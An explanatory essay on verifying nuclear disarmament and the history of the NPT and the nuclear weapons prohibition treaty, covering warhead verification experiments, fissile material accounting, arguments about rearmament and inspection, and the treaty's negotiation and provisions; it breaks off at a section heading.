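To verify that no nuclear weapons remain, inspectors would have to confirm that states destroy the warheads they declare and search for any they do not. Inspectors have almost no experience of either. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

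The US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties mainly counted missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large and hard to hide, whereas a warhead can be kept in a storeroom. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that satellite images may show something being moved but not whether it is nuclear.

A state could cheat by sending a fake warhead to a dismantlement plant in a sealed container and keeping the real one elsewhere. Inspectors can't just open the container, because a warhead's design is secret, and many lawyers and officials think the NPT forbids nuclear powers to reveal it to others. A machine could measure the object and show only a green or red light. But the owner would worry that the machine was storing secrets, and the inspectors would worry that someone had rigged it to show green. Modern chips have too many tiny parts for either side to check them all.

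In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around this in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, which was partly funded by Global Zero. They published a fuller version in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly puts an equal number of marbles in two buckets, then empties one bag into each. If Bob counts 5,357 marbles in each bucket, the bags must have matched, but he can't tell how many marbles came from each bag. To guard against cheating, Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets, and Bob inspects nine before she uses the tenth.

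For a warhead, the marbles are neutrons. Inspectors first need a reference warhead that they already believe is genuine. The test then compares other warheads with it:

1. The owner privately measures how many neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at each point.
2. The owner loads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total up to a fixed number, the same as if nothing had been in the beam.
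3. The inspectors randomly choose which set of loaded detectors to put behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
4. Both objects go in the beam, and the inspectors count the totals.

Suppose the fixed number is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through at one point. The owner loads the detector there with a count of 300. After the test it shows about 1,000, like every other detector, so the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 800 through, the detector shows about 1,100. Chance usually moves the count by only about 32 either way, so a difference of 100 is suspicious, and similar differences at many points would be conclusive.

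An owner who knew about the fake could load its detectors with 200 instead of 300 to get the right total. But the inspectors might put those detectors behind the reference warhead. The totals would then be 900 for the warhead and 1,100 for the fake. With two objects, the owner has a 50% chance of escaping detection once and about a 3% chance of escaping it five times. Glaser (2015) gives similar figures of 50% confidence after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also exposes the owner's secrets, because the totals are no longer all the same.

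The 2012 results came from computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method with real neutrons in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. Their detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to hack. They tested one object that matched the reference and four that did not. Measuring the matching object revealed nothing about how its cubes were arranged, and the detectors could pick out objects that were significantly different. The experiment used only seven detectors, one viewing angle and no nuclear material.

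Kowitt and colleagues have since used real uranium. Their device contains about 500 ordinary electrical components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for both sides to X-ray or take apart. It counts neutrons at one energy that highly enriched uranium absorbs strongly and at another that it doesn't. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference six times larger than the statistical error. But the test objects were thin plates, and the team had no plutonium. They have not yet tried the device on an object made of the right material in the wrong shape.

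Some of these methods also have limits in how well they keep a warhead's design secret. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested a related method that uses X-rays and gives inspectors one number per measurement. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, simulated 1,030 such measurements and worked out the layers inside simple spheres, which resemble a basic warhead. They assumed a perfectly round object with a known centre and left out the foil that the full method uses to disguise the readings. The result gives the owner a reason to limit how many measurements inspectors can take, although it doesn't break the method.

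All the comparison tests also depend on the reference warhead being genuine, because if it is a fake, every matching fake passes. Vavrek and colleagues call this an open problem. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, suggest taking a weapon at random from those in service. This seems sensible, since a state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. But this method wouldn't provide a reference for old types of warhead no longer carried by any missile or bomber, and two-thirds of the world's warheads are in storage or retired.

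A genuine warhead still has to be dismantled, and its owner will want to do that out of the inspectors' sight. In exercises in 2019 and 2022, described by Hiroshima for Peace, France and Germany practised checking that no nuclear material went missing while the inspectors were outside. An earlier exercise by the United States and Britain, in 2010 and 2011, showed that technology alone would not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted.

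These problems look solvable by governments that want to solve them, but few have put much effort into it. A 2009 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace volume on abolition observed that none of the nuclear-weapon states had even one employee working full-time on how to verify the elimination of its arsenal.

### Finding what nobody has declared

Even a perfect warhead test would work only on objects a state hands over. To look for hidden weapons, inspectors would have to estimate how much bomb material the state had ever produced, subtract what it had used or declared, and see what was missing.

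*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from IPFM, an independent group of experts, puts the world's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 1,240 tonnes. If inspectors knew the amount to within 1%, they would be unsure about 12.4 tonnes. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so that would be enough for about 500 weapons.

Uncertainty about plutonium stocks adds to the problem. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has 88 tonnes for weapons, give or take 8. At 8 kg a bomb, that margin alone is enough for 1,000 weapons. Russia could narrow it by opening its records and plants, but even a government's own records may not account for all its plutonium. The US Energy Department's accounts of American plutonium from 1944 to 2009 left 2.4 tonnes unexplained, about 2% of what the country had made or acquired.

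These gaps can arise without anyone hiding a bomb. Some material was stuck in pipes or went out with the waste, and some never existed but was recorded because early measurements were poor. But inspectors could not tell an honest mistake from a hidden stockpile of the same size.

Whether a hidden stockpile matters depends on how many weapons the treaty allows. A secret stock of 20 bombs would make little difference while Russia and the United States each had thousands, but if all other countries had given up their weapons, the country that held it would be the world's only nuclear power.

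Inspectors could also measure traces in the structure of old reactors to estimate how much plutonium they had produced, and could interview former staff. But Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped to develop the theory of deterrence, pointed out in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and that a government could hide it from radiation detectors at the bottom of a well. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could put such a plan in doubt.

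Governments have done little to make the accounting easier. According to IPFM, international safeguards cover less than 1% of the world's highly enriched uranium, or under 8 tonnes. In 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and Russia formally left an agreement that required each country to dispose of weapons plutonium. France has said it will use material from its old warheads to make new ones if necessary.

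### Would a crisis start a race to rearm?

Schelling's deeper objection would apply even if every country disarmed honestly. The former nuclear powers would still have scientists, laboratories and civilian nuclear plants. He compared them to Switzerland, which in his view had no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He guessed that India could rebuild a bomb within weeks.

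In a serious crisis, each of these countries would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, so it would start rearming too. The first to finish could bomb its rival's nuclear plants, or threaten to do so unless the rival surrendered. Knowing this, the rival might attack first. Schelling concluded that governments would keep rearmament plans ready to carry out at once and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". Reagan's gas-mask argument at Reykjavik was a milder version of this argument.

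Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, had already attacked the goal of abolition in a 2007 Wall Street Journal article, "The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy". They thought that nuclear weapons would remain necessary for deterrence and that even aspiring to abolish them was counterproductive. Schelling's argument gives a reason to fear a world without nuclear weapons, and not only the process of disarming.

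The writer Jonathan Schell had offered an answer 25 years earlier in *The Abolition* (1984), which proposed that countries destroy their weapons but openly keep the ability to rebuild them. A government tempted to cheat would know it had nothing to gain, because its victim could rearm and retaliate within weeks. Schell also wanted to allow defences against nuclear attack, which could never stop thousands of bombs but could stop a few hidden ones. Deterrence would remain, but nobody could start a nuclear war by accident or in half an hour.

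Schelling accepted that a threat to rearm might deter. The disagreement is over whether the victim could still carry it out. Suppose each of two rivals needs 30 days to make its first bomb and can then make two a week. If one starts in secret and gets a two-week lead, it will have about five bombs when the other gets its first. The cheat could destroy all the places where the victim can build bombs if there were only three, but if there were 20, most would survive and the cheat would soon face retaliation. Schell's system could therefore be stable if countries scattered and protected their factories, though this would make them harder to inspect and would look a lot like preparing to cheat.

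Schelling's own history also gives some reason to doubt that every war could become nuclear. He lists eight wars since 1945 in which only one side had the bomb and did not use it. The United States even accepted defeat in Vietnam. If leaders with thousands of finished weapons could leave them unused, leaders without any might not rush to build them. But the stakes for the nuclear power were limited in most of those wars, so they are weaker evidence of what a government would do if it feared being conquered or thought its enemy was a week away from a bomb.

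Schelling compares how likely nuclear war would be with and without nuclear arsenals, but says little about how large it would be. The size matters too, because a war in which two countries improvised a handful of bombs would be terrible but would probably kill far fewer people than one fought with today's arsenals. He also uses as his baseline the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers. Since then, the number of usable warheads has been increasing and no treaty limits the largest arsenals, so a world without nuclear weapons could be as tense as he feared and still be safer than today's.

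### What enforcement would need

A world without nuclear weapons would need a way to stop a country that cheated. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment supported abolition but took the objections seriously. They saw the veto in the UN Security Council as a central problem, because Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France could each block action against themselves or a friend. Countries would want to know before they disarmed that cheaters would be punished. Perkovich and Acton also thought the major powers would need to make progress on the disputes that could lead them to war, such as the one over Taiwan.

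They also wanted tighter control of the civilian nuclear industry. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about enough for one bomb, from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. Kristensen and Korda list a commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands with a capacity of 5.1 million units a year, in principle enough for about 1,000 bombs. Its operators would have to reconfigure the plant first, and inspectors would probably notice. Enforcement would then depend on what governments did in the following weeks.

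Governments have a poor record of acting quickly on treaty violations. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation five years before withdrawing. The United States could tolerate that delay because it had its own arsenal to rely on, but in a disarmed world a rival might need only weeks to build a bomb.

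### When inspection makes a country less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse the intrusive inspections that might help with hidden weapons and slow enforcement, because inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An article in War on the Rocks has since applied the same reasoning to AI agreements.

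Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that limit allows, no deal can work, even though both states would be better off with one.

Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition for deterring cheating is

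[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is the benefit of the deal that a cheat would lose, *G* is what a successful cheat would gain and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

For example, let λ be 10%, *S* be 10 and *k* be 1. If *G* is 50, monitoring has to catch at least 33% of attempts. If *G* is 100, it has to catch at least 89%. Suppose that any monitoring that catches more than 60% would also reveal enough for a successful attack. Then a deal is possible if *G* is 50 but not if it is 100.

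Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of zero nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few secret bombs would matter most if countries were supposed to have none.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons to hide, but obstructed the inspections because he feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The fear was reasonable, since Washington was trying to do that. The obstruction convinced American officials that he was still hiding weapons, and it contributed to the invasion of 2003.

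Coe and Vaynman also examine arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War, and find that officials on both sides worried about what inspectors would see. This shows that the problem is common, but not that it decides every case. At Reykjavik, for example, Gorbachev offered on-site inspections, and the talks broke down over missile defence. The model also treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out the senators and weapons designers who shaped the deals described earlier. In her new book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman adds domestic politics and argues that uncertainty after a change of leader can make agreements easier.

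The trade-off is milder for some kinds of inspection than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on producing bomb material to be easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because enrichment plants and reactors are large and few, while a government could assemble bombs at many military bases. This favours banning production of the material first. But a production ban would not account for the material countries had already made, which is the source of the 496 uncertain weapons.

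Inspection is probably riskiest shortly before zero, when arsenals are small. A country with 4,000 warheads can let inspectors see some of its bases and still be sure it could retaliate. If it has 50 missiles on trucks, its safety depends on nobody knowing where they are. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger similarly expects the relatively small nuclear forces in South Asia and the Middle East to make it harder to combine monitoring with security. Every nuclear-armed state would have to pass through that stage, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are already close to it.

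## How the prohibition treaty was made and what it says

Most governments without nuclear weapons complained that they had kept their side of the NPT bargain while the five nuclear-weapon states still had thousands of warheads. In 1995 they also agreed to make the treaty permanent, though its expiry date had given them some leverage over the five. They got a series of promises in return, and when those produced little, some of these governments looked for a way to act without the nuclear powers.

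### How the NPT became permanent

After 25 years, the NPT's members had to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, with Jayantha Dhanapala presiding.

The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted a permanent treaty. Indonesia warned that this would divide the world for good into nuclear haves and have-nots. It proposed renewing the treaty every 25 years, which would have brought the next decision in 2020. Venezuela wanted only five more years.

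*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States secured the treaty's extension. An extension needed a majority of all the treaty's members, not just of those attending. Only 84 of 140 members had attended the previous conference, in 1990, and with that turnout 71 of the 84 would have had to vote yes. American officials therefore had the 1995 meeting moved from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomatic missions. President Clinton sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico, which both opposed the American proposal. His secretary of state, Warren Christopher, pointed out that American aid had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse.

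Halfway through the conference, a majority for permanent extension looked certain. South Africa had suggested pairing it with a statement of principles and a stronger review process, and this became the basis of a compromise. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, call the result a package deal:

- Members would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before each one.
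- They adopted principles on disarmament, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons.
- They extended the treaty indefinitely.
- They called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which the Arab states had demanded because of Israel's arsenal.

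The NPT's members never voted on its indefinite extension. The decision, reproduced in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, notes that "a majority exists" for it. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) explains that this wording let some governments claim a consensus, while others could tell people at home that they had only acknowledged the majority.

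The two sides immediately disagreed about what they had exchanged. The chief American negotiator, Thomas Graham, said the extension was legally binding and the other decisions only "politically binding". Indonesia's ambassador said all three decisions had equal importance. The test ban was the only disarmament measure with a deadline. Mexico had also wanted the nuclear powers to stop testing in the meantime, but France and China weakened this to a promise of "utmost restraint", and both carried out tests within months.

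Craig and colleagues argue that the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, compared diplomacy after the Cold War to playing in "Yankee Stadium". But the leverage was weaker than Craig and colleagues' argument implies, because most non-nuclear states relied on the NPT to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb, so a threat to let it expire would have been hard to believe. Fixed renewals would still have given them regular chances to demand progress before agreeing to another term. After the treaty became permanent in 1995, they could complain every five years, but it would continue regardless.

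### The World Court's opinion

Some of the same governments also turned to the courts. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The question came from the World Court Project, a campaign by lawyers' and peace groups including IPPNW, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026).

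The Court answered on 8 July 1996. The main findings in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) were:

- No rule of international law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons (unanimous).
- No rule comprehensively prohibits it either (11 votes to 3).
- The threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake (7 to 7, with the president's casting vote).
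- States have an obligation to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations (unanimous).

The Court was less evenly divided over legality than the tied vote suggests. Three of the seven judges who voted against the third finding had also voted against the second, so they presumably thought the Court should have condemned nuclear weapons more firmly.

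An advisory opinion doesn't bind governments, and the exception for extreme self-defence covered the situation the nuclear powers say they keep the weapons for. But campaigners could use two parts of the opinion. The fourth finding went beyond Article VI, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. The Court also observed that states had outlawed biological and chemical weapons through specific treaties but had no such treaty for nuclear weapons. Governments that wanted a ban later called this the "legal gap".

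### The promises of 2000 and 2010

The NPT's members seemed to make progress at their first review conference after the extension. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states, got the five nuclear powers to accept stronger language. According to Arms Control Today's *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document*, the five were eager to ease other members' frustration. The final document listed 13 practical steps, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. In the sixth step, the five gave "an unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals but set no date.

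Several of the other steps were specific enough to check. Members were to bring the test ban treaty into force early and, within five years, negotiate a treaty against producing bomb material, but neither has happened. The United States and Russia were to bring into force START II, a second treaty cutting long-range weapons, but they never did. The conference also called on them to preserve the ABM Treaty as "a cornerstone of strategic stability", but the United States left it in 2002.

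The 2005 conference failed to agree on a final document. In 2010, a year after Obama's Prague speech, members agreed on an action plan with 22 items on disarmament. Much of it restated what the nuclear powers had agreed to ten years earlier, including the "unequivocal undertaking" and the 13 steps. It also asked the five to report in 2014 on their progress. The United States and Russia carried out one item by bringing New START into force.

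### Three failed conferences

No review conference has agreed on a substantive final document since then. The immediate cause in 2015 was a dispute over the Middle East resolution that had helped to secure the NPT's extension in 1995. According to the United Nations, the draft told the secretary-general to convene a conference on the proposed weapons-free zone in the region by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this. The American delegate said the initiative had to come from all the countries of the region, and the Canadian delegate complained that the text tried to impose an outcome on Israel, which is not an NPT member. Arms Control Today's *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus* reports that members had also clashed over the pace of disarmament.

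In August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces were occupying.

The NPT review conference failed on 22 May 2026 because of a dispute over Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. He said that no single state had blocked consensus and that other sections had also caused difficulties.

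Disarmament was not the immediate cause of any of these three failures. But when the 2026 conference broke down, it was no longer clear how much the non-nuclear states would have gained from success. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that between the first draft and the last, negotiators removed a call for a successor to New START, criticism of countries expanding their arsenals, and the principle that an indefinite NPT does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", which is less than Article VI already requires.

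The consensus rule therefore caused two problems for states that wanted disarmament. The nuclear powers could weaken a document until they were comfortable with it, and a dispute about something else could still prevent its adoption. The last two failures came too late to explain why states made the prohibition treaty, but they suggest that its supporters were right not to expect much from the next few NPT conferences.

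### Why campaigners turned to humanitarian harm

In the 2010 document, every NPT member, including the five nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". This statement turned out to be more useful than the action plan. *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Ritchie, Borrie and Caughley, 2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the origins of the prohibition treaty to that statement.

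Diplomats had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and stability, subjects on which the nuclear powers could claim special knowledge. The humanitarian argument focused instead on how many people a nuclear explosion would kill and whether anyone could help the survivors. Doctors and relief agencies knew at least as much about these questions as generals did. Distant countries also had a reason to be involved, because fallout and climate damage would spread beyond the states at war.

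The prohibition treaty had precedents. Groups of willing governments, working with campaigners, had banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 because of the harm these weapons did to civilians. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but by 2017 the landmine treaty had 162 members and the cluster munitions treaty had 102.

Copying this approach for nuclear weapons meant leaving the usual forums. NPT conferences and the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that was supposed to negotiate the treaty on bomb material, both work by consensus. In the UN General Assembly, unlike the Security Council, no country has a veto, so a majority can start a negotiation that the rest oppose.

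### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway held the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, with nearly 130 states attending. The conference concluded that no country or international body could adequately help the victims of even a single nuclear explosion. Mexico held a second in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states. In the summary, the Mexican chair went beyond the medical evidence and argued for a binding treaty, reasoning that governments had usually outlawed a type of weapon before eliminating it. Austria hosted the third in Vienna that December, with 158 states.

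India and Pakistan attended all three conferences, and the United States and Britain went to Vienna. The governments of the other five nuclear-armed states did not take part in any of them.

Support also grew through a series of joint statements at UN and NPT meetings. Ritchie and colleagues count 34 countries supporting the statement in October 2012, 80 the following spring, 125 in October 2013 and 155 a year later. Signing committed a government to very little, since the statements expressed concern about nuclear weapons but did not call for a ban.

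At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued a pledge "to fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and invited other countries to join. By August 2015, 114 countries had done so, and it became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. It didn't mention a new treaty, but Ritchie and colleagues describe it as a "thinly veiled call" for one. The difference between the 155 countries behind the October 2014 statement and the 114 behind the pledge gives a rough idea of how many were worried about nuclear weapons but not ready to ban them.

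### What ICAN contributed

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups that grew out of IPPNW, launched in 2007. Many campaigners then wanted a nuclear weapons convention, a detailed treaty that would schedule the elimination of every arsenal and set up inspections. But like Global Zero's plan, such a treaty could not work without the nuclear-armed states. ICAN came to favour a simpler ban that other countries could adopt on their own. It hoped the ban would stigmatise the weapons and put pressure on governments that relied on them.

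ICAN coordinated the campaign groups at the humanitarian conferences and lobbied governments to endorse the pledge. Representatives of about 100 non-governmental organisations then took part in the treaty talks. Mukhatzhanova (2017), in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*, calls their participation unprecedented for a negotiation on nuclear weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

ICAN's influence is hard to separate from that of the governments it worked with. Only governments could propose and vote on resolutions, and Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa led the diplomacy. Several of them had been pressing the nuclear powers to disarm since the 1990s. ICAN's clearest contribution was probably to persuade frustrated governments that a treaty without the nuclear-armed states was worth having.

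### From a working group to a mandate

After the 2015 NPT conference failed, the General Assembly set up a working group on disarmament that was open to every country. It met in Geneva in 2016, and no nuclear-armed state took part. Allies of the United States argued for a step-by-step approach that began with the test ban and a treaty on bomb material, neither of which had advanced since the 1990s. Australia called for a vote on the final report, and a majority voted to recommend that the General Assembly hold a conference in 2017 to negotiate a ban.

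The General Assembly approved the talks first in its committee on disarmament and then in a full session.

| Stage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group report, August 2016 | 68 | 22 | More than a dozen |
| Disarmament committee, October 2016 | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| General Assembly, December 2016 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| Treaty text, July 2017 | 122 | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear-armed states split in the October vote. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained and North Korea voted in favour. All nine stayed away from the talks.

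The vote of 122 to 1 therefore exaggerates how much the world agreed. Opposition fell from 35 votes to one mainly because the opponents did not attend. Still, 122 is about three-fifths of the world's states, and support had held steady since the committee vote in October, even though supporters were now voting on an actual text.

### Four weeks of negotiation

Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, chaired the talks in New York. They lasted one week in March 2017 and just over three in June and July. Under the rules, delegates would try for consensus but could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority.

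In the first week most countries agreed to aim for a short treaty with strong prohibitions. Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela wanted to add a timetable for disarmament, but found little support. Whyte Gómez circulated a first draft on 22 May, a second on 27 June and a third on 3 July. Between drafts, four small groups worked on different articles at the same time, and smaller delegations complained that they could not follow them all.

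The leading governments wanted to finish by 7 July. They saw growing tension in East Asia, no progress between Washington and Moscow, and a new American president about to review his country's nuclear policy, and they thought they might soon lose their chance. They also feared that longer talks would raise more disagreements. On 5 July Whyte Gómez resisted almost all further changes to the text. This annoyed several delegations, but most accepted that reopening one article could undo agreement on the others. World Politics Review's *Why the New Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is So Polarizing* reports that some experts called the result a "shotgun treaty".

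The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, asked for a vote on the last day. It voted against the treaty because the text was inconsistent with its obligations to the alliance. Singapore abstained, citing the lack of time and the rejection of its proposal on the transit of nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland voted in favour despite doubts about the provisions on testing and inspection, but neither has signed the treaty.

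The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2017 and was to take effect 90 days after the fiftieth state ratified it. Honduras was the fiftieth, on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Unlike Global Zero's accords, it did not need any nuclear-armed state to ratify it, so those states could not keep it from taking effect, but it also had no legal effect on them.

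### What Article 1 forbids

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons. For countries without them, much of this repeats the NPT. Article 1 goes further than the NPT by also banning members from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, assisting with any forbidden activity, or allowing another country to station its nuclear weapons on their territory.

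The ban on threatening to use nuclear weapons drew unexpected objections from Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland. They pointed out that the UN Charter already prohibits threats of force, and they worried that a special rule for nuclear weapons would weaken the general one. According to Mukhatzhanova, the Charter seems to cover a threat against a particular country in a particular situation, while supporters of the ban wanted to outlaw the standing threat of retaliation on which deterrence depends. The treaty included the ban, so a member cannot legally have a policy of nuclear deterrence.

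The ban on stationing would require a NATO country hosting American bombs to send them back if it joined. The ban on assistance is broader but vaguer. It forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, but the treaty doesn't define these words. Nor does it mention alliances, and the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, has joined. But a member probably could not help to plan nuclear strikes or ask an ally to threaten them on its behalf. Most of the thirty or so countries under the American nuclear guarantee would therefore have to change their defence policies to comply, even those that host no nuclear weapons.

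The negotiators left two other questions partly open:

- **Transit.** Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and others wanted to stop nuclear weapons passing through members' territory. Austria and Mexico replied that nobody could check this. A ban would also have fallen mainly on the United States, whose missile submarines patrol the Atlantic and Pacific. The treaty does not mention transit, but Cuba, Ecuador and Peru said they would treat it as a form of forbidden assistance.
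- **Testing.** Sweden, Switzerland and others feared that a second ban on tests would undermine the 1996 treaty. Iran and Cuba wanted to go beyond that treaty and cover computer simulations and subcritical tests, which use bomb material without setting off a nuclear chain reaction that sustains itself. Whyte Gómez settled on the single word "test". Cuba, Iran and Nigeria said they would read it as covering every kind, but the conference did not adopt that reading.

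Article 16 forbids reservations, so a government can't join while exempting itself from a rule it dislikes.

### Two ways for a nuclear-armed state to join

Article 4 lets a nuclear-armed state either disarm and then join, or join and then disarm. The June draft added the second option. The first meeting of members, held in Vienna in 2022, set the deadline for destroying the weapons.

| | Disarm, then join | Join, then disarm |
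|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The state eliminates its whole programme before the treaty takes effect for it | It takes weapons out of service immediately and destroys them within 10 years, with a possible extension of up to 5 |
| Plan | None required | It submits a plan within 60 days, negotiates it with an international authority and needs the members' approval |
| Verification | The authority checks that the elimination is irreversible | The authority checks the elimination as the plan proceeds |
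| Agreement with the IAEA on inspecting nuclear material | Talks start within 180 days of joining, and the agreement takes effect within 18 months of joining | Talks start no later than the end of the plan, and the agreement takes effect within 18 months of their start |

The option of disarming first resembles what South Africa did before it joined the NPT. Article 4 does not apply to South Africa, though, because it covers only countries that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017. South Africa only had to declare its old programme under Article 2.

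Even the largest arsenals could physically be dismantled within ten years. Russia would have to dismantle about 540 warheads a year and the United States about 500, well below their historical averages.

The requirement to take weapons out of service immediately would be much harder to accept. It would end a country's deterrent on the day the treaty took effect for that country, even if its warheads existed for another decade. Article 4 applies this requirement regardless of what other nuclear-armed states do. They could agree to join at the same time, but the treaty has no mechanism for arranging it.

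A country that hosts someone else's weapons must have them removed within a deadline that the 2022 meeting set at 90 days.

### Inspections of civilian nuclear industry

For countries that never had nuclear weapons, the treaty relies on the IAEA's existing inspections. Each must at least accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that the nuclear material a country has declared stays in peaceful use. Sweden, Switzerland and others also wanted to require the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared material. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt opposed this, as they had in other forums.

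Under the compromise, which Ireland suggested, each country must keep whatever obligations it has when it joins. A country with the Additional Protocol can't drop it, but one without it doesn't have to accept it.

Former nuclear-armed states must accept stricter inspections, which also give assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material. In practice, this means the Additional Protocol. Mukhatzhanova finds it hard to imagine the nuclear powers agreeing to permanently tighter inspections than everyone else. The difference is reasonable, because a country that once built bombs knows how to build them again and may have hidden some material. But the same reasoning would justify strict inspections for any country with a large nuclear industry, which the treaty doesn't require.

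Critics also worried that a country such as Iran might leave the NPT, join the prohibition treaty and claim it was still promising not to build a bomb. The final text makes this less attractive, because the country would have to keep accepting any inspections in force when it joined. Iran voted for the treaty but has not signed it.

### Victims, withdrawal and amendments

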